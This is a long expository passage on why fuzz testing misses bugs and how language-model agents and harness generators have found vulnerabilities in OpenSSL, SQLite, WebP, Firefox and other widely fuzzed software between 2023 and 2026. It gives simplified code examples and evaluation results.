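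The estimate assumes the odds stay the same from one input to the next. But a coverage-guided fuzzer changes its own odds, because each file it saves can bring new code within reach. When Böhme and Falk ran AFL on the library libxml2, coverage grew slowly at first and then unexpectedly sped up. The estimate also covers only behaviour that the fuzzer can produce through its harness and that the tester has chosen to count, so it gives no information about bugs in code the harness never calls or bugs that no oracle reports.

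### Harnesses that stopped short

When NSS, Mozilla's cryptography library, verified a digital signature, it copied the signature into a 2,048-byte buffer without checking that it fit. A longer signature overwrote the data after the buffer. Ormandy (2021), who found the bug, traced the original code to 2003 and concluded that the bug had been exploitable since 2012. A separate Mozilla library protected Firefox, but other programs that relied on NSS's standard function for checking certificates were vulnerable.

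This was the kind of mistake that Miller's students had found in 1990, but it was in NSS, a library that several groups had tested thoroughly. NSS was one of the first projects in OSS-Fuzz. Mozilla also fuzzed it separately and ran nightly tests with AddressSanitizer, which detects this error easily. A commercial static analyser had been checking the code since 2008.

The main failure was in the harnesses. Mozilla's developers had written a separate one for each part of the library. One turned random bytes into objects such as encryption keys, then threw them away without using a key to check a signature, so the fuzzer could have produced an oversized key many times without triggering the bug. Ormandy also criticises the developers' 10,000-byte limit on inputs, although a signature of just over 2,048 bytes would have fitted within it.

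OSS-Fuzz hid the gap by combining the coverage from all the NSS harnesses. The total showed that fuzzers were running the faulty code extensively, but they ran it through harnesses with fixed certificates, such as one that tested the messages between a browser and a server, so the signature was always a normal size. Ormandy recommended that OSS-Fuzz report coverage separately for each harness. He found the bug with an experimental fuzzer that recombined pieces of certificates and recorded which functions had called which, but he thought that even rudimentary fuzzing could have found it years earlier.

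GStreamer, which plays audio and video on many Linux desktops, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a researcher at GitHub Security Lab found 29 vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. According to GitHub, it had only two active harnesses, which together reached about 19 percent of its code. By comparison, OpenSSL had 139 harnesses, and those for the compression library bzip2 reached 93 percent of the library's code.

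GitHub's *Uncovering GStreamer secrets* lists bugs that ordinary oracles can detect, including a use-after-free in the code for Matroska video files. It also argues that sample files, the usual starting point for a fuzzer, work badly for media formats. A typical video is almost entirely picture and sound data, so a random change rarely touches the fields that describe its structure.

The PDF library Poppler did better, with 16 harnesses and about 60 percent coverage. But two Ubuntu document viewers that use Poppler also include DjVuLibre, a library for an older scanned-document format, and the OSS-Fuzz build left DjVuLibre out. The same researcher found a critical vulnerability in it, and a colleague showed that an attacker could take over a computer if its user opened a malicious file.

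### Lines that ran 1,910 times

Even when the harness reaches the right code, coverage records only that a line has run, and the bug may appear only for certain values. GitHub gives an invented example from a web server, which in simplified form is:

```c
size = length / (4312 - padding);
```

If the sender of a request sets `padding` to exactly 4,312, the program divides by zero and crashes. A fuzzer had run the function 1,910 times without trying that value, but a coverage report would mark the line as tested. GitHub's researcher deals with this by adding artificial branches for different ranges of a chosen variable, so that the fuzzer saves inputs that move the variable into a new range. Doing this for every variable would create too many branches, so a person has to select the important variables.

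Some bugs need large or slow inputs, which fuzzers avoid to save time. AFL normally limits files to about a megabyte, but one bug in libxml2 appears only with more than two gigabytes of input. A bug in Poppler required a counter to go up about 4.3 billion times, which took 12 hours, but fuzzers commonly stop a test after a fraction of a second.

### The WebP bug needed about twenty exact bytes

In September 2023 Google fixed a vulnerability that attackers were already exploiting in the library for WebP images. Isosceles' *The WebP 0day* argues that someone had probably used the same bug to install Pegasus spyware on the iPhone of a person working for a civil-society group in Washington.

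Some WebP images use Huffman coding, a form of compression that gives common values short codes and rare values long ones. The decoder builds tables of these codes from a description in the image. The developers calculated the most memory that valid tables could need and set aside that much. But the decoder wrote each table into memory before it finished checking that the table was valid, and some invalid tables ran past the end of that memory.

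Here the harness, the coverage and the oracle were all adequate. OSS-Fuzz's records showed that its fuzzers had run this part of the decoder extensively. SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities* reports that two of the project's seven existing harnesses crashed when given a suitable file, and that AddressSanitizer identified the error. The fuzzers had never generated such a file, which needed valid tables that filled nearly all the available memory, followed by a particular kind of invalid table. If one bit was wrong, the decoder usually rejected the image harmlessly.

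SRLabs tried to find the bug with AFL++, using several configurations and restricting coverage feedback to functions involved in the crash. Three days of fuzzing found nothing. When SRLabs supplied a file with two thirds of the necessary tables, AFL++ still took about 40 hours to find the bug.

SRLabs estimated that the fuzzer had to guess about 20 bytes without any sign that it was getting closer. This is the problem from the four-byte example, where a program compares all of `RIFF` at once and a partly correct guess looks the same as a wrong one. Twenty bytes have 256²⁰ possible values, or about 10⁴⁸. If only one were right, a fuzzer that tried a million a second would need more than 10³⁴ years on average. Many combinations work, so the actual time would be shorter, but SRLabs still considered the search hopeless, and more machines would have made no practical difference.

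Isosceles suspected someone had found the bug by reading the code. It left open whether symbolic execution could find the bug, while SRLabs thought only a mathematical proof of memory safety was likely to reveal it. People who read code can ask why a check is missing, however unlikely random inputs are to trigger the bug. Language models have since found other bugs that years of fuzzing missed.

### A leak that AddressSanitizer could not detect

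Engineers at the French security company Quarkslab were fuzzing libslirp, which provides network connections for the emulator QEMU. Their fuzzer triggered a serious bug, but they did not notice. *Snapshotting our way to CVE-2026-9539* (Marchand, 2026) explains what went wrong. Researchers at another company, STAR Labs, reported the bug in May 2026, around the time Quarkslab's fuzzer was triggering it.

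The bug resembles Heartbleed. TCP, the internet's main transport protocol, lets a sender mark part of the data as urgent and state where that part ends. libslirp checked the stated position against the size of the wrong buffer. If libslirp held only 8 bytes of data but the sender had marked 2,048 as urgent, it calculated 8 − 2,048 using numbers that cannot be negative, and the result wrapped around to more than four billion. It then sent the entire block of memory it used for the connection, which could include data left over from an earlier one.

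AddressSanitizer did not report the faulty reads because they stayed within a 128-kilobyte block that libslirp manages itself, and AddressSanitizer treats the whole block as memory the program may use. The harness for the library's own fuzzers could not open TCP connections properly, so it did not run this code as a real connection would.

Marchand describes two ways to detect the bug. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer has an optional check for unsigned numbers that wrap around, but someone has to sort the real errors from the deliberate uses. Alternatively, the developers can add instructions that mark the unused part of each block as forbidden, which is more work but does not depend on a side effect of the bug.

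### Leap years and other wrong answers

The libslirp bug at least involved memory and a suspicious subtraction. Many errors of logic involve neither, as in this function:

```c
int is_leap(int year) {
    return year % 4 == 0;
}
```

A function that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year is wrong for 1900 and 2100, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. A fuzzer can call the function with every possible year and report nothing, since it never crashes or misuses memory. A fuzzer can miss a program that accepts an expired password or shows one customer another's bill for the same reason. SRLabs cites Shellshock as the kind of vulnerability that fuzzers do not look for. Bash executed commands hidden in text that it should only have stored, without failing in any way that a simple oracle would recognise.

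Differential testing runs two programs that should give the same answer and reports any input on which they differ. With a correct function as the oracle, random testing finds the bug in `is_leap` easily, after about 133 tries on average, because the two functions disagree on 3 years in every 400.

The method needs a second program that does the same job, and it misses mistakes both programs share. It also raises false alarms where a standard allows more than one answer. Without a second program, a tester can write a rule the output must obey, for example that any 400 consecutive years contain 97 leap years. Zalewski's compression check is another example. These rules work well for mistakes their authors thought of. For questions such as who may read a file, the rule depends on what the developers intended, and often nobody has written that down in a form a program can check.

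### How researchers compared their fuzzers

Because a fuzzer can fail in so many ways, a developer who claims that a new one is better than an old one needs good evidence. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) examined 32 fuzzing papers and found problems with the experiments in all of them. For example, in 17 of the papers the researchers did not report how many times they ran each fuzzer, and Klees and colleagues inferred that they ran it once.

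To find out whether this mattered, they compared AFL with AFLFast, a modified version that its developers had reported to be better. Most configurations had at least 30 runs of 24 hours. The following are median numbers of crashing inputs, which AFL's own method counted as distinct, for `nm`, a tool that lists the names in a compiled program:

| Starting files and running time | AFL | AFLFast |
|---|---|---|
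| Empty file, 24 hours | 448 | 1,239 |
| One small valid program, 24 hours | 23 | 24 |
| Three sample files, 6 hours | 0 | 4 |
| Three sample files, 24 hours | 14 | 8 |

AFLFast's results ranged from far ahead of AFL's to behind them, depending on the starting files and the running time. Comparisons of single runs were even less reliable. With an empty starting file, one AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run found about 800, even though AFLFast had the higher median.

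The counts exaggerated the number of bugs. Klees and colleagues took 57,142 supposedly distinct crashing inputs for another program, `cxxfilt`, and applied its developers' later fixes one at a time. Nine fixes eliminated all the crashes. Klees and colleagues recommended that researchers use many runs, several sets of starting files, at least 24 hours and a statistical test, and that they count known bugs where possible.

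In *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) checked 150 papers published between 2018 and 2023. Some practices had improved. Only 21 papers failed to state the number of runs, and only 27 percent used running times under 23 hours, whereas about half of the earlier papers had used less than a day or given no clear time. But 63 percent used no statistical test, and 15 percent used one with five runs or fewer, which may be too few for the test to work.

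With three runs of each fuzzer, no difference is large enough to pass the usual statistical test, because the test uses only the order of the results. The six results can be ordered by fuzzer in 20 ways, and one fuzzer wins every comparison in two of them. A result that one-sided would therefore occur by chance 10 percent of the time, and researchers conventionally require less than 5 percent.

Schloegel and colleagues also checked 339 CVE numbers that researchers had claimed as discoveries. Developers had fixed or acknowledged 43 percent of them and ignored 20 percent, some of which were in abandoned projects. Another 11 percent were invalid, and the rest were still confidential. In one case, six CVE numbers referred to a single bug.

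Schloegel and colleagues then tried to reproduce results from eight papers and could not fully confirm any of them. The FuzzJIT paper had reported that the tool covered 16 to 33 percent more code than Fuzzilli in three JavaScript engines, but they measured 2 to 12 percent less. They suspect that the original comparison used an outdated version of Fuzzilli. DARWIN, which won a conference award, chooses its alterations with a method modelled on evolution. When they replaced that method with random choices, they found no significant difference in the results. They picked papers that had caught their attention while reading, so the failure rate may not be typical of the field.

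Careful comparisons of fuzzers take a lot of computing time. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) describes 616 experiments on how starting files, running time and other choices affect the results. The experiments took more than 284,000 hours of processor time, or about 32 years.

### Reading claims about a new tool

The same checks apply to tools that do not fuzz. The older tool should be up to date and have the same starting material and computing budget as the new one, and both should be run enough times to rule out luck. The number of accepted fixes means more than the number of crashes or CVEs. Böhme and Falk also advise comparing how long each tool takes to find the same bugs, since even a small increase in the number of bugs found can reflect a large difference in efficiency.

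Known bugs make such comparisons possible. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), for instance, tests language models on 77 published bugs from 43 open-source projects. But information about a known bug can leak into the test. SRLabs at first reported that AFL++ had found the WebP vulnerability, then discovered that someone had accidentally included a partly corrupted image among the starting files. A language model's training data may likewise include a published report of the bug.

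What it means for a bug to have survived years of fuzzing also depends on whether the fuzzers ran the faulty code. WebP's fuzzers ran it but had almost no chance of triggering the bug, so a tool that found it would have done something they could not. After seven years in OSS-Fuzz, about 81 percent of GStreamer's code was still untested, so a new harness for an ordinary fuzzer might have found many of the same bugs.

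## Language models write the test harnesses, 2023 to 2026

New harnesses would let ordinary fuzzers reach untested code, such as most of GStreamer's, but writing them takes time and knowledge of the library. The programmer has to choose functions that handle outside data, call them in the right order with arguments of the right form, and free the memory afterwards. In 2023, Google's OSS-Fuzz team began using language models to write harnesses.

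A harness can be very short and still be wrong. This one tests an invented function, `parse_date`, which expects a piece of text:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    parse_date((const char *)data);
    return 0;
}
```

Text in C normally ends with a zero byte, and `parse_date` reads until it finds one. The fuzzer supplies `size` bytes and does not add a zero. The function can therefore read past the last byte, and AddressSanitizer reports a memory error even though the library is not at fault. The harness should have copied the bytes and added the zero. But it compiles, runs and reaches the right code, so anyone who checked only those things would accept it.

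### Draft, compile, repair, run

Google divides a developer's work on a harness into five steps:

1. Draft the harness.
2. Compile it and repair any errors.
3. Run it and fix obvious mistakes.
4. Run it for longer and find the cause of each crash.
5. Fix the vulnerabilities.

In August 2023 Google's system handled the first two steps, writing a harness and getting it to compile. It gave the model some fixed examples, tried to compile the harness the model wrote, and passed any compiler errors back for another attempt. By January 2024, when Google published the software, the harnesses were reaching new code in 160 projects. For many other projects, the model had not produced any working harness.

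The model made up details of libraries it had not seen, so Google's engineers indexed the projects in OSS-Fuzz. Each request could then include the relevant definitions, the places where other code uses a function, and the project's existing tests. The engineers also had the model carry out steps 3 and 4, and its harnesses improved because it could see what happened when they ran.

By November 2024 the system had increased coverage in 272 C and C++ projects by a total of more than 370,000 lines, an average of about 1,360 lines per project. The gains were uneven, and in one project coverage went from 77 lines to 5,434.

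Fuzzing with the new harnesses found 26 vulnerabilities. Google points out that the projects had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours, but much of that time went into other code because the old harnesses never reached the newly covered lines. The bug in cJSON, a small library for reading a common data format, is more surprising because a person had already written a harness for the faulty function, and the model's harness still exposed a new vulnerability in it. As with the NSS signature bug, fuzzers had run the function without the conditions that made it fail.

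### Two decades in OpenSSL

The best known of the 26 is CVE-2024-9143, in OpenSSL. Some elliptic-curve encryption does arithmetic on polynomials whose coefficients are all 0 or 1. After each multiplication, the program divides by a fixed polynomial, such as *x*⁷ + *x* + 1, and keeps the remainder. The fixed polynomial must have no factors, so it must end in 1, or it would be divisible by *x*. OpenSSL let the calling program supply this polynomial, and if the final 1 was missing, OpenSSL could read or write outside its arrays.

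Google believes that the bug was about twenty years old and that the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it. The advisory from OpenSSL (2024) suggests why. In every protocol that OpenSSL's developers knew of, a curve is either identified by name or described in an encoding that cannot express a polynomial without the final 1. Certificates use that encoding too, so a harness that feeds certificates to OpenSSL would never produce the bad value. The model's harness presumably called the low-level functions directly.

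For the same reason, few attackers could have used the bug. OpenSSL rated its severity as low and did not issue a special release, although it could not rule out that an attacker could use the bug to run code in some unusual program. Google reported the bug on 16 September 2024, and the fix appeared a month later.

Google calls it one of the first vulnerabilities in critical software that language models discovered, though the model wrote the harness and ordinary fuzzing with that harness exposed the error.

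### The AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final. Zhang, Park and colleagues, several of whom were organisers or members of finalist teams, describe the rules and analyse the results in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026).

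In the final, each system worked alone for about 143 hours on 53 tasks built from open-source projects. It could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. Some tasks covered a whole program and others only a recent change to one. An input that triggered a bug earned up to two points, and a working patch earned up to six. Late submissions earned less, and frequent wrong ones lowered the score. The organisers had written most of the bugs themselves, basing them on old ones, so that the bugs could not be in the language models' training data.

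They also supplied harnesses for all but five tasks, which did not count towards the score. The Challenge therefore mostly tested what language models can add once somebody has written a harness.

In the August 2024 semifinal, the systems found 22 planted bugs and patched 15, according to DARPA (2024). They also found one real bug in the database SQLite. In the final, they found 54 of 63 planted bugs and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The share of planted bugs found rose from 37 to 86 percent, though the tasks were different. DARPA originally counted 70 planted bugs in the final, so some accounts give lower percentages.

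The systems also found bugs that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these, six in C programs and 12 in Java, along with 11 patches, all for Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such bugs in 10 projects, 12 of them patched.

A patch can stop a crash without properly repairing the program. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, the planted bugs and inputs that triggered them. For 53 of the 63 bugs, it wrote a patch that passed every automatic test, but experts who read these patches judged 20 of them wrong. Some only suppressed the symptom, and others changed what the program did.

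### What 152 dollars paid for

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task and compared this with bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. But DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a successful task as any input that triggers a bug, patch, assessment of a static-analysis report, or correctly grouped set of these. A single bug could therefore count several times for one team, and again for each other team that found it.

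The seven teams spent 359,000 dollars in total, 82,000 of it on language models. That is about 6,600 dollars for each of the 54 distinct planted bugs, which overstates the cost of finding a bug because seven systems were doing the same work. Team Atlanta, the winner, spent 103,300 dollars and found 43 planted bugs by the original count, or about 2,400 dollars per bug. Its spending also covered its patches and the real bugs it found, but not two years of its members' time.

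### How much was ordinary fuzzing?

All seven finalists ran ordinary fuzzers on many processors. Six also used language models to write short programs that produced files for the fuzzers to start from. Five had agents that tried to construct an input that would trigger a particular suspected bug. An input that failed could still be useful, because the fuzzer could alter it further.

*ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how Team Atlanta ran libFuzzer, AFL++ and a related tool side by side on C programs and shared useful inputs among them. The team spent 73,900 dollars on computing and 29,400 on language models. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing and conventional program analysis and spent only 1,100 dollars on models, yet it found 41 planted bugs, two fewer than the winner. It finished sixth, partly because it lost most of its patch points because of a fault in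 its submission software.

Zhang and colleagues ran plain fuzzers on the harnesses that led to planted bugs, to see what fuzzing could do alone. Each harness ran on 16 processor cores for up to six hours, and the researchers combined the results of three runs.

| Language | Planted bugs | Found by plain fuzzing | Missed by plain fuzzing, found by finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 |
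| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 |

Ordinary fuzzing could therefore have found about 32 of the finalists' 54 bugs. The experiment favours the fuzzers somewhat, because in the competition nobody told the systems which harnesses mattered. On the other hand, the organisers had made many of the C bugs easy to find so that they could test patching and the recognition of duplicates.

The Java results are better evidence that the models helped. Many of those bugs required input in a strict format, or text that matched a pattern after decoding. These conditions are hard for a fuzzer to meet for the same reason as the one-step comparison with `RIFF`. A language model can read the condition in the source code and write a program that produces input to satisfy it. The models also did well when a task pointed to a recent change, and 15 of the 22 bugs in the last column came from such tasks. Zhang and colleagues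 attribute most of the advantage to language models because several teams had added little else to their fuzzers, but nobody reran the systems without the models.

Reliability probably affected the ranking more than either method. Two of the leading teams stopped scoring partway through, probably because Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space when compiled with all its harnesses. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only plain fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three if it had kept running.

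### Forty-four crashes that were the harness's fault

Outside the competition, someone still had to supply the harnesses. For *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026), Sheng, Chen and colleagues asked the maintainers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about working with AI-written harnesses. Most never replied. Those who did worried mainly about false reports, because earlier automated tools had sent them convincing reports of crashes that were actually caused by faulty harnesses.

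The researchers built Quartet-Fuzz, a system that checks a harness before anyone relies on the crashes it produces. The harness must contain no bugs of its own, use the library as its developers intended, call it through public functions where possible, and reach code where a memory error could occur. One agent studies the library's documentation and the programs that use it, and must cite a file and line for every rule it infers. A second agent writes the harness and then tries to break it with inputs aimed at the mistakes the agent is most likely to have made.

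They used it to write 115 harnesses for 23 projects. Testing these produced 81 crashes. The system traced 44 to the harness and 37 to the library. The 44 harness crashes do not give a typical error rate, because some inputs were designed to expose faulty harnesses. But without the checks, more than half the crashes could have become false bug reports.

Sheng and colleagues reported the 37 library bugs, plus five more that they found by starting some of the fuzzers from better inputs. Developers fixed or confirmed 29 of the 42, rejected two and had not yet decided on 11. The paper's false-positive rate of 4.8 percent assumes that all 11 undecided reports are correct. Among the 31 reports that developers had decided on, the rate is 6.5 percent.

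People make the same mistakes when they write harnesses. The researchers ran their checks on 586 harnesses already in use in OSS-Fuzz and found 53 faults, 45 of which maintainers confirmed. One OpenSSL harness had missed a bug because it called functions in the wrong order. After the researchers corrected it, the harness exposed a read outside a buffer that had been in the code for the old DES cipher for more than 25 years.

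They also compared harness generators on 100 functions for which people had already written good harnesses. Each harness ran for ten minutes, ten times, without sample files:

| Harness written by | Harnesses that worked | Average line coverage |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 17.7% |
| Quartet-Fuzz | 96 | 17.7% |
| Google's system | 64 | 10.8% |

A harness that did not work counted as zero coverage. Among working harnesses, average coverage was about 18 percent for Quartet-Fuzz and 17 percent for Google's system, so most of the difference in their overall averages came from failed harnesses. Quartet-Fuzz's developers ran the comparison and modified Google's software to fit the test. Both systems used the same 2026 model, and a harness cost about two dollars. At that price, writing a harness is no longer the expensive part, but someone still has to check that its crashes come from real bugs.

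### FuzzingBrain V2 returns to the Challenge

Some of the same researchers had entered the AI Cyber Challenge and finished fourth. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a new version of their system on the 40 planted C bugs. The new version found 36, compared with 14 for their original entry and 29 for Team Atlanta.

This was a much easier test than the final. The new system used models released after the competition, worked on one task at a time, and was given the harness and sanitizer that would reveal the bug. It is fairer to compare the system with the plain fuzzers of Zhang and colleagues, which also had the right harnesses and found 30.

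FuzzingBrain V2's agents read the code, describe suspicious places, and try to construct inputs that make the program fail there. They do not write harnesses. One fuzzer runs in the background throughout, and a second tests and alters the agents' inputs. The background fuzzer found 21 of the 36 bugs, often within seconds. When the researchers removed it, the system still found 35 but took longer. Without the second fuzzer, it found only 19.

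It succeeded on two bugs in the data-transfer tool curl where both the finalists and the plain fuzzers had failed. For one, the agent had to work out from the source code how to encrypt the input. Another planted bug, which few other systems found, was in code that looked up the seconds of a timestamp in a table with entries for 0 to 59. A leap second is numbered 60, so the program read past the end of the table. An earlier check rejected any leap second that had never occurred, so a random date would almost always fail. The agent ran the program, saw that its inputs were not reaching the table, and tried historical leap seconds until one did.

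The 40 attempts cost 1,786 dollars, or about 50 dollars per bug found. Sheng and colleagues also tried the system on live projects, with a budget of about 200 dollars for each. The paper's abstract reports that the system found 29 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 12 projects, and that maintainers confirmed and fixed all 29. The introduction gives a higher total of 41 vulnerabilities in 19 projects, but does not state that maintainers confirmed them all.

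## Language-model agents on code that had been fuzzed for years, 2024 to 2026

In mid-2023, Project Zero had started building agents like those in FuzzingBrain V2, but without a fuzzer running alongside them. By 2026, such agents were finding bugs in OpenSSL, FFmpeg, Firefox and Chrome, all of which fuzzers had tested for years.

### Naptime gives a model a debugger

Glazunov and Brand (2024) described Naptime, a Project Zero system that gives a language model tools like those a human researcher uses. A code browser shows the source of any function and the places that use it. A Python interpreter does exact arithmetic and builds complicated inputs. A debugger runs the program on an input and can pause at a chosen line to show the values of variables.

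When the model reports that it has made the program fail, a separate controller runs the program to check. Naptime compiles the program with AddressSanitizer, so many memory errors that would otherwise go unnoticed count as failures. The automatic check also makes it practical to attempt the same task many times. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would consider several theories in one attempt, but this worked badly, so they ran separate attempts and used the controller to identify any that succeeded.

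They tried Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests from Meta on which language models had scored poorly. In the original version, the model received the source code of a small C++ program and had to reply at once with an input that exposed its bug. It could not run the program or even write out its reasoning. Glazunov and Brand considered this unrealistically hard. The table gives their results for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, where 1 is a perfect score:

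| Tests | Original method, 1 attempt | Original method, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflows | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Harder memory errors | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On the buffer overflows, one attempt with the tools did far better than twenty without them. On the harder tests, the tools made little difference to a single attempt, and most of the gain came from repeated attempts. The second row uses a corrected version of the tests. Some of the original programs contained a check that crashed them on any unexpected character. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 when that shortcut was available.

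Glazunov and Brand did not think models could yet help much with their daily work. Every test program was small, was guaranteed to contain a bug, and took its input in a known way. In real software, a large part of the job is deciding where to look for bugs.

### Big Sleep starts from old bugs

Naptime became Big Sleep when Google DeepMind joined the project. In November 2024, Google Project Zero gave two reasons why the team began with variant analysis. Attackers kept using bugs that resembled ones already fixed, so fuzzing was evidently not catching them. A known bug also gives the model a place to start and a plausible theory that somebody made a similar mistake nearby.

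The researchers chose SQLite for their first large trial because Team Atlanta's system had found a bug in it during the AI Cyber Challenge. They collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones. They then gave the agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the text and description of a change and asked it to look for related problems in the current version.

In early October 2024 the agent found a write outside an array. SQLite numbers the columns of a table from 0, but it uses −1 for the row's own identifying number, which is not an ordinary column. A function that handles a built-in table of number series did not allow for this. In simplified form, it did the following:

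```c
position = column - 1;   /* if column is -1, position is -2 */
found[position] = i;     /* writes before the array begins */
```

The agent found this bug while looking for another. It had started from a change to how SQLite combines the conditions in a query, and it suspected a mistake there. Its first test did not run because that copy of SQLite lacked an extension the test needed. The agent searched for a built-in table to use instead, chose the number series, and triggered a failure in a different function from the one it suspected.

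SQLite's developers had written a check in that function that the position was between 0 and 2. The check was active in the copy the agent tested, so it served as the oracle. The agent had described the supposed bug only vaguely before the check failed, but afterwards it identified the cause correctly. Released copies of SQLite leave out such checks, so the program would have overwritten memory, probably in a way that an attacker could exploit. The developers fixed the bug the day they received the report, before it reached any official release. The team believed it was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety error in widely used software.

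### 150 hours with AFL

The query that triggered the bug was short, so the team investigated why fuzzers had missed it. The harnesses were part of the reason, as they had been in NSS and GStreamer. OSS-Fuzz's harness for SQLite did not include the number-series extension, and another harness contained an older version of the function without the bug. Somebody had set up AFL for the right program, but few people seem to have used that setup.

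The researchers then ran AFL on the right program, using sample files that contained the necessary keywords, but it had not found the bug after 150 hours of processor time. They also tried making the task easier, for example by adding the keywords to AFL's dictionary, but AFL seemed able to find the bug quickly only when a sample was already very close to the failing query. Coverage was a poor guide, presumably because the faulty lines run in the same order whether the column number is 1 or −1.

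This was a weak test of fuzzing. The 150 hours of processing equal about six days on one processor core, whereas Fratric had given each browser the equivalent of 32 years. AFL's random changes also make most database queries invalid, so SQLite rejects them immediately. A fuzzer that builds queries from a grammar, as Domato builds web pages, would have been a stronger comparison. The team acknowledged that a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. Google later compared Big Sleep with such a fuzzer, Fuzzilli.

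### A bug that attackers already had

SecurityWeek noted that the 2024 bug never put users at risk because it was in unreleased code. In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite bug, CVE-2025-6965, which was in released versions. Walker (2025), in *A summer of security*, called it a critical flaw "known only to threat actors" and said they might soon have exploited it.

The SQLite maintainers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), described the bug more modestly. They said an attacker who could already insert database commands into an application might cause an integer overflow that made SQLite read past the end of an array. The bug scored 7.2 out of 10 for severity, which the standard scale classes as high rather than critical.

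This Big Sleep search started with clues from Google's threat researchers. A Google spokesperson told The Record (*Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*) that the researchers had found traces of attackers preparing to use an unknown vulnerability but could not identify it. They passed the clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find it. Google would not describe the clues or the attackers, so outsiders cannot judge how far the clues narrowed the search or confirm that the attackers had the same bug.

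### All twelve flaws in an OpenSSL release

On 27 January 2026 OpenSSL released fixes for twelve vulnerabilities, all found by a system built by the security company AISLE. AISLE had started searching OpenSSL in August 2025. Another researcher had independently reported one of the twelve.

OpenSSL rated one of the flaws high, one moderate and ten low. Of the twelve, four allowed writes outside a buffer, five caused crashes through invalid memory addresses, and one made a computer set aside too much memory for a compressed certificate. The most serious flaw was the same mistake as in the program that reads a visitor's name. A type of encrypted message includes a starting value for the cipher, and OpenSSL copied that value into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it fit. OpenSSL copied the value before checking that the message was genuine, so an attacker needed no key.

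The remaining two flaws gave wrong results without a crash. With some signature methods, OpenSSL's command for signing files read only the first 16 megabytes of a file and reported success. The same command, when used to verify the file, would accept any change to the rest. In the other flaw, a low-level encryption function could leave up to 15 bytes at the end of a message unencrypted. A fuzzer with an ordinary oracle would miss both flaws, just as it would miss the error in the leap-year function.

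AISLE says that some of the bugs dated back to 1998. The two most serious were newer, since neither affected OpenSSL 1.1.1 or the older 1.0.2. In a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026), the company said it had found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities with 2025 CVE numbers. That is a large share for one system, given that OpenSSL has well over a hundred fuzzing harnesses. AISLE's announcement gives neither the cost of the search nor the number of reports that OpenSSL's developers rejected, so the system's efficiency is hard to compare with a fuzzer's.

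### Claude tries fuzzing first

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues gave the model the source code and ordinary tools, including debuggers and fuzzers, but no special instructions for using them. They describe three of the bugs in detail.

In two of these cases, Claude first fuzzed the program and then analysed the code by hand. It found nothing with either method, so it changed its approach. For GhostScript, which processes PostScript and PDF files, it read the history of changes to the code and found an earlier security fix. It then looked for other places that called the same function without the fix, and found one. Claude turned to this kind of variant analysis after two failures, whereas Google's researchers had set it up for Big Sleep in advance.

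OpenSC, software for smart cards, joined several strings using a C function that does not check whether the result fits in its buffer. Claude found this code by searching for functions that programmers often misuse. Fuzzers had rarely run the code because many conditions had to hold first.

The third bug shows why reaching the right line may not be enough to expose a flaw. CGIF, a library for GIF images, was written on the assumption that compression never makes data larger. GIF compression builds a table of sequences it has already seen and replaces later occurrences with short codes. When the table is full, the compressor inserts an extra code to clear it. With certain data, the output can then become larger than the input and overrun its buffer. Tests could run every line and branch of CGIF without causing the overrun. To construct a file that triggered it, Claude had to work out how the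 compression behaves.

### 112 reports to Firefox

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Opus 4.6 looked for bugs in Firefox. The model first reproduced a high percentage of the known vulnerabilities in older versions. Its training data might have included descriptions of those bugs, so the team then gave it the current version, where any bug it found had to be new.

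After twenty minutes, Claude reported a use-after-free in the JavaScript engine. While the researchers were confirming and reporting it, Claude produced fifty more distinct inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla asked them to send everything in bulk, including crashes that might have nothing to do with security. Claude examined nearly 6,000 C++ files, and the researchers submitted 112 reports. Mozilla classed 22 of the bugs as vulnerabilities, all of them found within two weeks. Fourteen were high-severity, almost a fifth as many as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

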